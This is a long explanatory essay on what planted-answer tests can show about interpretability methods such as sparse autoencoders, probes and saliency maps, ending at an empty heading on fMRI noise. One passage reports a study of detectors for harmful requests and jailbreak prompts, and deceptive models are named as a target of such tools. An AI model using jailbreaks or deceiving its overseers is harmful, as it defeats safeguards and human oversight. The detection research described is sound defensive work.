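# What tests with planted answers can and cannot show about interpretability methods

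## Why interpretability methods are tested on planted answers

Interpretability researchers try to find out what artificial neural networks represent and how they compute their outputs. A network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through layers of simple numerical units, and the values of those units for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts millions or billions of connection weights automatically, so the people who built a network can read every number in it without knowing what any of them stands for. An interpretability method uses those numbers to produce a claim about the network, for example that certain pixels determined the classification or that a certain layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

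Checking a claim about the inside of a network is harder than checking the network's outputs. To test an image classifier, researchers collect photographs, ask people what each one shows, and count how often the classifier agrees. Nobody can supply such labels for the inside of a trained network, because its features, the properties of the input that it represents, are usually unknown, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Researchers therefore estimate the features and judge the estimates by proxy metrics. One metric measures how well a description in words predicts when a supposed feature is active, and another measures how much editing the feature changes the network's output. The two scores can disagree, because a feature may fit its description well and still play no part in what the network does.

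Researchers don't even agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word in current work: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. Two people using different definitions would write different answer keys for the same network.

Human expectation is a poor substitute for an answer key. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that detects baseball bats. A person would expect the network to rely on the bat, but it might instead rely on the hitter and the glove, which tend to appear in the same pictures. An explanation that highlights the glove would then be correct, but an examiner who expects the bat would mark it wrong. This is a particular problem because people use such explanations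 partly to catch networks that rely on the wrong thing.

Researchers therefore create the answer first. They write a generator, a program or training procedure that produces test data or test networks with a planted answer, and check whether the method finds it.

### The methods under test

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats input attribution, probing and mechanistic methods as separate families. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, belong to the first family and score each part of the input by its importance to the output. For images, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

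A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict a property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in French, without changing the network itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers pushed into the hidden layers, and the comparison also fits their limits. A good probe score means that the property can be read from the activations at that point, but it doesn't show whether any later computation uses it.

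Much of the work on language models also assumes a particular geometry. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature is a direction in activation space, and the activations on a given input are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A network can then represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, a single number can represent two features if positive values stand for feature A, negative values stand for feature B, and each is read back with a unit that cuts off everything below zero. This fails only on inputs that contain both features. If each feature is rare, such inputs are rarer still, and Shi and colleagues note that the unexplained share of each feature's variance then approaches zero, whereas a purely linear readout always leaves at least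 half of it unexplained. Because of superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features, which makes neurons hard to interpret one by one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it turns an activation vector $a$ into a list of latent activations $f$, and $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{a}$:

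$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The dictionary entries are called latents, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2$ while keeping the number or size of the active latents small. The objective does not refer to the network's true features, because nobody knows what they are. Researchers hope that a sparse and accurate reconstruction will use those features anyway.

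Circuit discovery is the search for the components that carry out a particular computation and the links between them. The components can be neurons, larger blocks of the network or SAE latents. On a subject-verb agreement task, for instance, Shi and colleagues report that circuits of roughly 100 latents account for most of a small language model's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons account for only half.

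Evidence for a circuit usually comes from interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, the researcher can run the model on "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If "are" now gets a higher probability than "is", that component carries the number of the subject, at least on sentences like these.

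### Where a correct answer can come from

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier with two techniques. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, as an indirect sign of neural activity. In spike sorting, an electrode picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of many nearby neurons at once, and software assigns each spike to a neuron. Both techniques use statistical analysis to infer hidden activity from a mixed signal, and the recordings don't include correct answers to check the results against.

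In a fully synthetic test, the tester generates both the signal and the background. To test a spike sorter, for example, the tester simulates the neurons and the electrode noise on a computer and gives the sorter the resulting trace. The tester then knows the correct answer for every spike, but has to guess every property of the noise.

A hybrid test adds known signals to real data or to a real network. In spike sorting, the tester inserts spikes of known shape and timing into a real recording. The background is realistic, but it also contains real spikes that nobody has labelled. The tester can count the planted spikes that the sorter missed, but an extra neuron in the sorter's output may be an error or a real cell.

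Directly measured truth comes from a second, independent measurement of a real system. For example, while one electrode records many neurons at once, a researcher can place a second electrode in or against one of them to record that cell's spikes unambiguously. This gives a true answer for a real brain, but only for one cell at a time.

Language models have no equivalent of that second electrode. The closest substitute may be a network trained on board game moves, because the rules determine the board position from the moves. Shi and colleagues report such a test on chess. Their coverage score measures how well single latents classify properties of the board. The best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured only part of the information in the activations. But the board properties describe the input, and the network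 may well represent other things that no one has listed.

A null test reverses the procedure by running the method on a system that certainly lacks what the method looks for, to see whether it reports a finding anyway. The best-known case from neuroscience is a dead salmon that researchers placed in an fMRI scanner and showed photographs of people. Without a correction for the thousands of voxels tested, the analysis marked some of them as active. The obvious equivalent for neural networks is a network with random weights, before any training. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, both SAEs and saliency maps have produced plausible interpretations of such networks. But the outcome depends on the measure. In the chess test, SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.11 for coverage, compared with 0.48 for SAEs trained on the trained network.

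### Scores, and a perfect one that misleads

Suppose that a tester plants 100 features and a method reports 80, of which 60 are correct. Recovery, also called recall, is the share of planted items that the method finds, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 0.75, and the other 20 are false discoveries. A method can buy recovery by reporting everything and precision by reporting almost nothing, so testers often combine the two in the F1 score:

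$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recovery}}{\text{precision} + \text{recovery}}$$

In this case it comes to 0.67.

A test with planted answers needs a rule for what counts as correct. For directions, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Some studies pair each latent with one planted feature and average the similarities. Others count a feature as recovered if any latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also score when latents fire, treating each latent as a detector for its closest planted feature and computing precision and recall over the samples. Percentages from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable.

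Explained variance needs no planted answer at all, which is why it is so common on real networks. It is the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\text{Var}(a)}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect copy. A value near 1 does not necessarily mean that the method has found the right features, as a case with two features shows.

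Plant one feature along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0,1)$. Let them always fire together and at equal strength $c$, where $c$ varies from input to input and is often zero. Every activation vector is then $(c,c)$. Now take a dictionary with a single latent, along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. When this latent takes the value $\sqrt{2}\,c$, the reconstruction is

$$\sqrt{2}\,c \times \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (c,c)$$

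The error is zero on every input, so explained variance is exactly 1. But the latent's cosine similarity with each planted feature is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so by the 0.8 rule the method has recovered neither feature.

The sparsity penalty in the training objective also favours the wrong dictionary. A dictionary with the two correct directions would reconstruct the data perfectly too, but it would need two active latents where the merged one needs one. If the penalty is on the sum of the latent activations, it is $2c$ for the correct dictionary and about $1.41c$ for the merged one. A firing score would not reveal the error either, because the merged latent is active exactly when each planted feature is, so it has perfect precision and recall as a detector of both.

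If two features always fire together at equal strength, nothing in the data distinguishes them from one feature along the diagonal. The planted answer is then not identifiable, which arguably makes the example somewhat unfair. But suppose the first feature fires alone on 5 of every 100 active inputs, with all strengths equal to 1. The data now contain what a method would need to tell the features apart, yet merging them barely lowers the reconstruction score. The merged latent reproduces only half of the squared length of the activations on those five inputs, but 98.7 per cent over all hundred. Someone who used the merged latent to switch off the first feature would also switch off the second.

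### From planted shapes to planted features

Tests with planted answers have been used for longer on attribution maps than on SAEs. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 that pasted an object from one photograph onto the background of another, so that the tester knew which region the classifier relied on. Their own benchmark, SMERF, extended the idea to networks that combine several regions. Its images are 64 pixels square and contain up to three objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. In one setting, the label is positive only if both boxes are present. After training, the researchers checked the network on new images of every combination of objects. By comparing images that differed in a single object, they could confirm which objects drove the output. A correct map for this network highlights both boxes but not the letter.

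Kim and colleagues set a lenient pass mark that required more than half of the total attribution to fall on the right objects. When the network relied on one object, most methods passed on average. In the five settings with more complex reasoning, only one method in one setting passed on every combination of objects they scored. When they made the test a hybrid by replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores dropped well below the pass mark even for simple reasoning.

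*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tests for a subtler error, which is to treat suppressor variables as important. These are inputs that have no connection with the answer on their own but help a network cancel noise, such as patches of background that reveal the general lighting. An earlier benchmark with purely linear data, by two of the same researchers and others, had found that popular methods wrongly give such inputs a good deal of importance. *XAI-TRIS* made the problem non-linear. The planted answer is a Tetris-like shape of four blocks on a background of white noise, smoothed noise or real photographs. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods. When the shapes could move and rotate on smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. A crisp shape on a blurred background is an easy target for an edge filter,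 but a method that can draw on the whole network should still do better.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also has a weakness. They planted the answer in the images, but a network might solve the task using only some of the planted pixels. A map of just those pixels would accurately show what the network used but would be incomplete when compared with the answer key. They chose scores that penalize missed pixels less than wrongly highlighted ones, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

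Other researchers have tried to make the answer key better reflect what the network computes. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth rendered 50 artificial species of bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To estimate the beak's true importance, they delete it from a picture and measure how far the network's score for the species falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such pictures are not unfamiliar to the network. The estimate assumes that the parts contribute separately, which Hesse and colleagues say need not hold. Across 24 combinations of network and method, they found that explanations tended to locate the important areas but were unreliable about their relative importance. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) went further and built many of their test networks by hand, arguing that a key derived from the data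 need not match an imperfectly trained network. One of these networks has inputs that add the same constant to the score of every class. These inputs cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so a good attribution method should give them no importance.

Planted answers entered the study of superposition by a different route. In September 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know whether networks really store more features than they have dimensions. They wrote that "we don't have any ground truth for features", and so they invented some. Each input is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise the generator draws it evenly from the range between 0 and 1. A small network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

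$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, so the researchers can see from $W$ which features the network stores and how they overlap. With 20 usually active features and 5 dimensions, the network stores the 5 most important features at right angles and drops the rest. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the directions of five equally important rare features form a regular pentagon.

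Elhage and colleagues also planted pairs of features that always fire together but at independent strengths. When such features were rare, the network stored them side by side. As they became more common, it represented only their sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. This is the merged direction from the two-feature example, but here the network itself did the merging. So even in a system this small, the features planted in the data can differ from those the network represents. An SAE that reported a single direction would then describe the network correctly but still fail when checked against the list of planted features.

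Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on new SAE designs now includes some experiment with synthetic features. Their own generator has 16,384 such features in 768 dimensions. The InterpBench collection provides small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and larger synthetic tests do not settle that doubt.

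## Four views of what a planted test is worth

Researchers agree that a planted network may differ from a real one, but they draw different conclusions. Some treat a planted test as a minimum standard that a method should meet before anyone relies on it. Others stress that such a test covers only the kinds of structure its designer had in mind. Researchers with a statistical outlook first ask how often a method reports something when there is nothing to find. Others would rather test a method without an answer key, by checking whether it helps with a practical task. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

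### A minimum standard

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which is true by construction in the data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator. Real activations may fit the hypothesis only roughly, and they probably contain structure that no generator includes. The generated data should therefore be about the easiest an SAE will ever be given. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real language model, and they call this a "controlled lower-bound test".

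When an SAE does badly on a language model, its defenders can reply that the model's features may not be directions. That reply doesn't work for the generator, because its planted features are directions. No SAE design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried recovered these features perfectly, and they conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. Their results support the claim about SAEs well, but they go too far in ruling out the hypothesis as a cause, because an SAE that struggles with true directions could have additional trouble on a real model whose features are something else.

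Similar reasoning supports InterpBench, the collection of transformers with known circuits. If a search misses one of these circuits, the tester can rule out a wrong answer key. Instead of many possible doubts, the tester has only one, which is whether the planted network is realistic enough.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want researchers to develop new designs on synthetic data and then confirm the promising ones on language models. They do not claim that passing the synthetic test is sufficient. The test is a practical filter because training one SAE on the synthetic data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single processor, and the scores barely change from run to run, whereas scores on real models are noisy enough to hide a small improvement. The tester can also change one property of the data at a time to find out why a design fails.

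The weakest premise is that the generator is easier than a real network in every respect that matters. Its designers have to choose how many features it has, how strongly they correlate and how much their directions overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values. They estimate that their standard setting has about as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. If the real model has far fewer features, their test is harder than reality in this respect, and an SAE could fail it and still do a decent job on the real model. They also recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features, so no SAE of that size can recover everything. They argue that SAEs for language models are always too small as well. That's reasonable, but it makes the "lower bound" depend on a guess about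 real networks.

### Only what the designer thought of

A generator can only contain structure that somebody has thought of and managed to program. So passing the test shows that a method works on real networks if they resemble the generator, and nobody can check whether they do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns", phenomena that nobody has thought to model.

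Researchers want planted answers because they can help decide between methods that disagree. Suppose one method indicates that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, while another indicates eyes and tails. A sanity check can eliminate a method whose output has nothing to do with the network, but it can't choose between two methods that both pass. Testing both on a small network that researchers understand completely could show which is more accurate, but only for that network. Real networks are more complicated, and if they are complicated in a different way, the method that does better on the small network could do worse on a real one.

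It can also be hard to define the correct answer. Researchers can write down the mathematics used by a network that adds numbers on a clock face, so they know exactly what a correct interpretation would look like. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it takes to represent a cat. The weights describe the network exactly, but people can't read them, and a readable summary such as "it looks for ears and whiskers" leaves out nearly everything. Whoever plants an answer has to pick a level of description between these extremes, and nothing in a real network indicates which one to pick.

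Researchers who try to plant a circuit by training a test network in the ordinary way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind, but if they force the algorithm on it, the result may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces. Better engineering can ease both problems, but probably not enough for people to trust the score as they trust accuracy on a public image-recognition benchmark, which eliminates bad ideas even when their inventors were careless with statistics. Critics who make this argument generally still want planted benchmarks. They object to using them in place of ordinary scientific care, which means asking how a result could be wrong and running the experiment that would reveal it.

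The days of the week provide a concrete case of structure that most generators leave out. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked whether some features need several dimensions at once. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, whose joint distribution has one of two forms:

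$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

In the first form, the parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be. In the second, $b$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds are an example, since normally only one is present at a time. A feature that fits neither form, such as a continuous circle, is irreducible. If a point on the circle has the largest possible horizontal coordinate, its vertical coordinate must be zero, so the two coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent.

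Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed together. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week and the months of the year lay around a circle in calendar order. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average had almost as much effect as swapping in the whole activation from another question. GPT-2 had the circle too but got only 8 of the 49 right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

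An SAE has no good way to report a circle as one thing. To give both coordinates of a point it would need two active latents, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Engels and colleagues therefore expect it to learn many latents, each covering a short stretch of the circle. The reconstruction score gives no warning. Suppose points lie evenly around a circle and a dictionary has $k$ evenly spaced latents, of which only the nearest is active. The unexplained share of the variance is then

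$$1 - R^2 = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/k)}{4\pi/k}$$

If an SAE covers a circle with 20 latents, about 0.8 per cent of the variance is left unexplained. A researcher would see 20 apparently separate features and an explained variance above 0.99. An SAE could get a perfect score on a generator that contains only directions and still split curved features this way in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest curved features as a possible extension of their benchmark but expect them to be hard to score. It isn't obvious how many latents an SAE should use for a circle.

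The weekday circle turned out to be less simple than it looked, which complicates the obvious repair of adding circles to the generator. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found shifts, but the largest for clock times was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those for clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, whereas a step of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by more than an hour.

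When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They caution that part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and that a concept with seven values is more likely to look discrete than one like colour.

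If Gupta and colleagues are right, a tester who planted a continuous weekday ring after reading the 2024 paper would have planted the wrong answer. Their finding also bears on whether the weekdays are irreducible. Under the strict definition, seven isolated points are a mixture, and therefore reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution. In practice, Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility instead of applying that definition. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and others in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use the circle in its computation. A generator of activations has no later computation, so no test on it could detect whether a circle is used or only represented.

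This is a good argument against reading much into a pass, but it applies to every finite test, and a designer can't use it to decide what to add next. It also weakens the minimum-standard argument less than it might seem, because adding the missing structure would not help an SAE that already fails without it.

### Silence when there is nothing to find

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from a finite set of recordings of the network's activity. An estimate is of little use unless we know how much it would vary with new data and how often the same procedure would produce an equally impressive result when there was nothing to find. They therefore want every claim to come with a null test and a statement of uncertainty.

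A planted test doesn't automatically show whether a method returns nothing when there is no circuit to find. Suppose a circuit search always returns the ten highest-scoring components. It may do perfectly on a test network with a planted circuit of ten components, but it will also return ten components on a network without any circuit. Counting errors on the first network would never reveal this problem, because that network contains a circuit.

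Méloux and colleagues separate four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. First, the estimate may be unstable or lack a statistical correction. They consider the dead salmon in the scanner an easy case of this, because correcting for the number of comparisons would have been enough. Second, the permitted kind of explanation may fit the network badly, for example if it allows only directions and the network uses curves. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, the measurement may not match the claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read a property from the activations but claims that the network computes it. A randomised network is a good check for this last mistake. Even with random weights, activations carry information about the input, so a probe can correctly read a property from them, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network has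 learned it.

They consider the case of several equally good explanations the most serious. To make it precise, they treat an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network $C$. If a question $q$ comes from a chosen distribution $\mu$, the explanation's expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q(C)$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. An explanation is identifiable if it has a lower error than every other explanation the researcher permits, except those that differ from it only in ways that don't matter.

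Suppose components A and B of a network can each produce the correct output alone. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Both {A} and {B} pass this test, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because they are the same size. If an answer key listed only A, a method that returned B would get zero recovery despite passing the test. Further tests can distinguish the explanations. The behaviour survives when the researcher disables only A, which {A} does not predict, and when the researcher disables only B, which {B} does not predict. Together, these results favour "A or B". When no further test is available, Méloux and colleagues want the method to report all the surviving explanations, not an arbitrary one.

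The demands of Méloux and colleagues are easier to meet than they sound. A researcher can compare a trained network with 20 randomised versions of it, and if the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional 0.05. The researcher can randomise all the weights, or test a more specific alternative by resetting a single block or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Choosing among these is harder, because each rules out a different explanation and none is a network with nothing in it. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and they call the correction of dead-salmon errors a low bar. A method that finds nothing in a null network might find nothing in any network, so someone who accepts their whole argument still needs to test whether the method can recover a known answer.

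### Usefulness on real tasks

Another view assumes that nobody will ever have the answer key. People want interpretability for practical purposes, such as detecting when a model is deceiving them, and an imperfect account may be good enough for that. If a method has captured something important about a model, it should already make some task easier than a simple alternative does. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful real-world task, it isn't clear that anyone is making progress in understanding models.

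In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this standard to SAEs, in which they had invested heavily. They trained detectors of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model, on 4,046 prompts. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying) and new harmless disguises, such as asking for a harmful sentence in capital letters. They expected a detector based on a few SAE latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and therefore cope better with the new prompts.

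The SAE latents instead generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on fresh prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when they trained it on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

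The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. Inspecting their latents revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking for questions. Fixing this also improved the data for the linear probe that then beat the SAEs. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research, citing this project and similar results elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had found that SAE probes sometimes won on single datasets, but that adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent gain.

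Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect SAE might lose this contest. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and exclude the irrelevant ones. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the decision had not rested on this experiment alone, and that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether an ideal SAE should win. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. A usefulness test therefore also has an answer-key problem, since somebody has to guess which tasks a good method should improve.

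*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covered far more concepts, with 500 at each of four places in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, along with difficult counterexamples that used a related word in another sense. Methods had to detect the concept and to steer the Gemma model, which means altering its activations so that its answers include the concept. A second language model rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

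| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the SAEs on both tasks. But the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent. Much of the failure in detection was therefore due to the published labels, which a language model had written.

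Later work also made the steering result look less final. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, report that most of the gap closes if researchers choose latents by their influence on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. Their SAEs came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but still trailed prompting. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because the procedure selects concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, while Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from a general list. It shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs to steer a particular concept may still find no suitable latent.

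Méloux and colleagues share the practical outlook but reply that a usefulness test can also produce dead salmons (spurious findings) if it lacks a null or an estimate of uncertainty. The word-count method in *AxBench* illustrates this. It uses no information from the network, yet it scored 0.914 on the detection task, only slightly below the best. Most of the task can evidently be solved from the vocabulary of the texts, so a score of 0.94 is weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model, though it would have looked impressive without the word-count score for comparison.

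*AxBench* also depends on a planted answer. Wu and colleagues know which texts contain a concept because they asked a language model to put it there. Unlike a generator of features, *AxBench* plants the concept in the text and doesn't alter the network, so its answer key doesn't specify how the network represents the concept.

### Where the views part

The disagreement about what a pass shows is about whether the test is independent of the method. If the generator and the method rely on the same assumptions, a pass may show little more than that the software works. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could accept this, since they treat a pass as permission to continue. It is a bigger problem for anyone who later cites the pass as evidence for a finding about a real model.

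In each kind of test, a failure can have a cause other than the method, so it is less informative than it looks. The generator may make the problem harder than it is in reality, and a practical task may be one that even a perfect method wouldn't improve. Smith and colleagues would presumably accept an SAE that missed planted features if it helped to catch a deceptive model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would treat the same misses as a reason to change the design.

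Recovery scores also rest on the assumption that there is one correct answer. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models contain a definite set of "true concepts". Méloux and colleagues think the best explanation depends on the questions a researcher wants it to answer, and that there may be several best explanations even for the same questions. If so, a fair planted test would have to accept every explanation that fits, and the tester would have to know all of them.

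The dispute over whether scores transfer is the most practical of these, because experiments can address it. If the methods that do best on planted features also do best on language models, unknown unknowns are a much less urgent worry. But that comparison requires scoring the methods on language models, and the candidate measures are proxy metrics and usefulness tests, whose validity is also disputed.

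## Does a pass show more than shared assumptions? Evidence from fMRI and causal discovery

People who design a method and people who simulate data to test it often make the same assumption about real data. If the assumption is false, the method can pass the simulated test and still fail on real data. This has happened in at least two fields. In fMRI research, a standard way of finding active brain regions worked on simulated noise but produced far too many false findings on real scans. In causal discovery, researchers try to infer from a table of measurements which variables influence others. Leading methods did very well on simulated data because of a pattern that the simulations contained by accident.

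### How cluster inference works

A typical fMRI experiment compares two conditions, such as hearing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and looks for places in the brain where the signal differs. The software computes a separate test statistic for every voxel. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) gives a figure of roughly 50,000 voxels at the usual resolution of three millimetres. If a researcher accepted every voxel with a p-value below 0.01, about 500 would pass by chance, as the dead salmon's active voxels did, even if the two conditions had identical effects.

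Researchers therefore try to control the family-wise error rate, the probability that an analysis reports at least one false finding anywhere in the brain. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 50,000, so a voxel needs a p-value below one in a million. This is too strict because the tests are far from independent. Neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, and researchers make them even more alike by blurring the images before the analysis.

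Cluster inference uses this similarity. The researcher first chooses a cluster-forming threshold, usually p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and discards every voxel with a p-value above it. The software groups the remaining voxels that touch into clusters and counts the voxels in each. It reports only the clusters larger than a cutoff, which should be set so that noise alone would produce at least one such cluster in only 5 per cent of analyses.

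The difficult part is to work out how large the clusters in pure noise can get. Two of the three most common software packages, SPM and FSL, use random field theory, which describes smooth random images mathematically. The usual approximation for the probability that noise produces a cluster of $k$ or more voxels somewhere in the brain is

$$p(k) \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-m\, e^{-\beta k^{2/3}}\right), \qquad \beta = \left(\frac{1.33}{\bar{n}}\right)^{2/3}$$

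where $m$ is the expected number of noise clusters and $\bar{n}$ is their average size. Suppose that the 500 voxels that pass by chance form 20 clusters of 25 voxels on average. The cutoff for a 5 per cent error rate is then about 270 voxels.

The software can't observe $m$ and $\bar{n}$ directly, so it calculates them from an estimate of how smooth the images are. This calculation requires two assumptions about the noise. One is that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The other is that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. The third package, AFNI, does without the formula. It generates random noise, blurs it with a Gaussian filter and counts the clusters that appear. But blurring independent noise with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation $s$ gives exactly the assumed correlation at distance $d$:

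$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/4s^2}$$

With $s$ = 3.5 millimetres, a typical amount of smoothness, the correlation is about 0.6 at a distance of 5 millimetres, 0.13 at 10 millimetres and practically zero at 20 millimetres.

### Simulated noise and real scans

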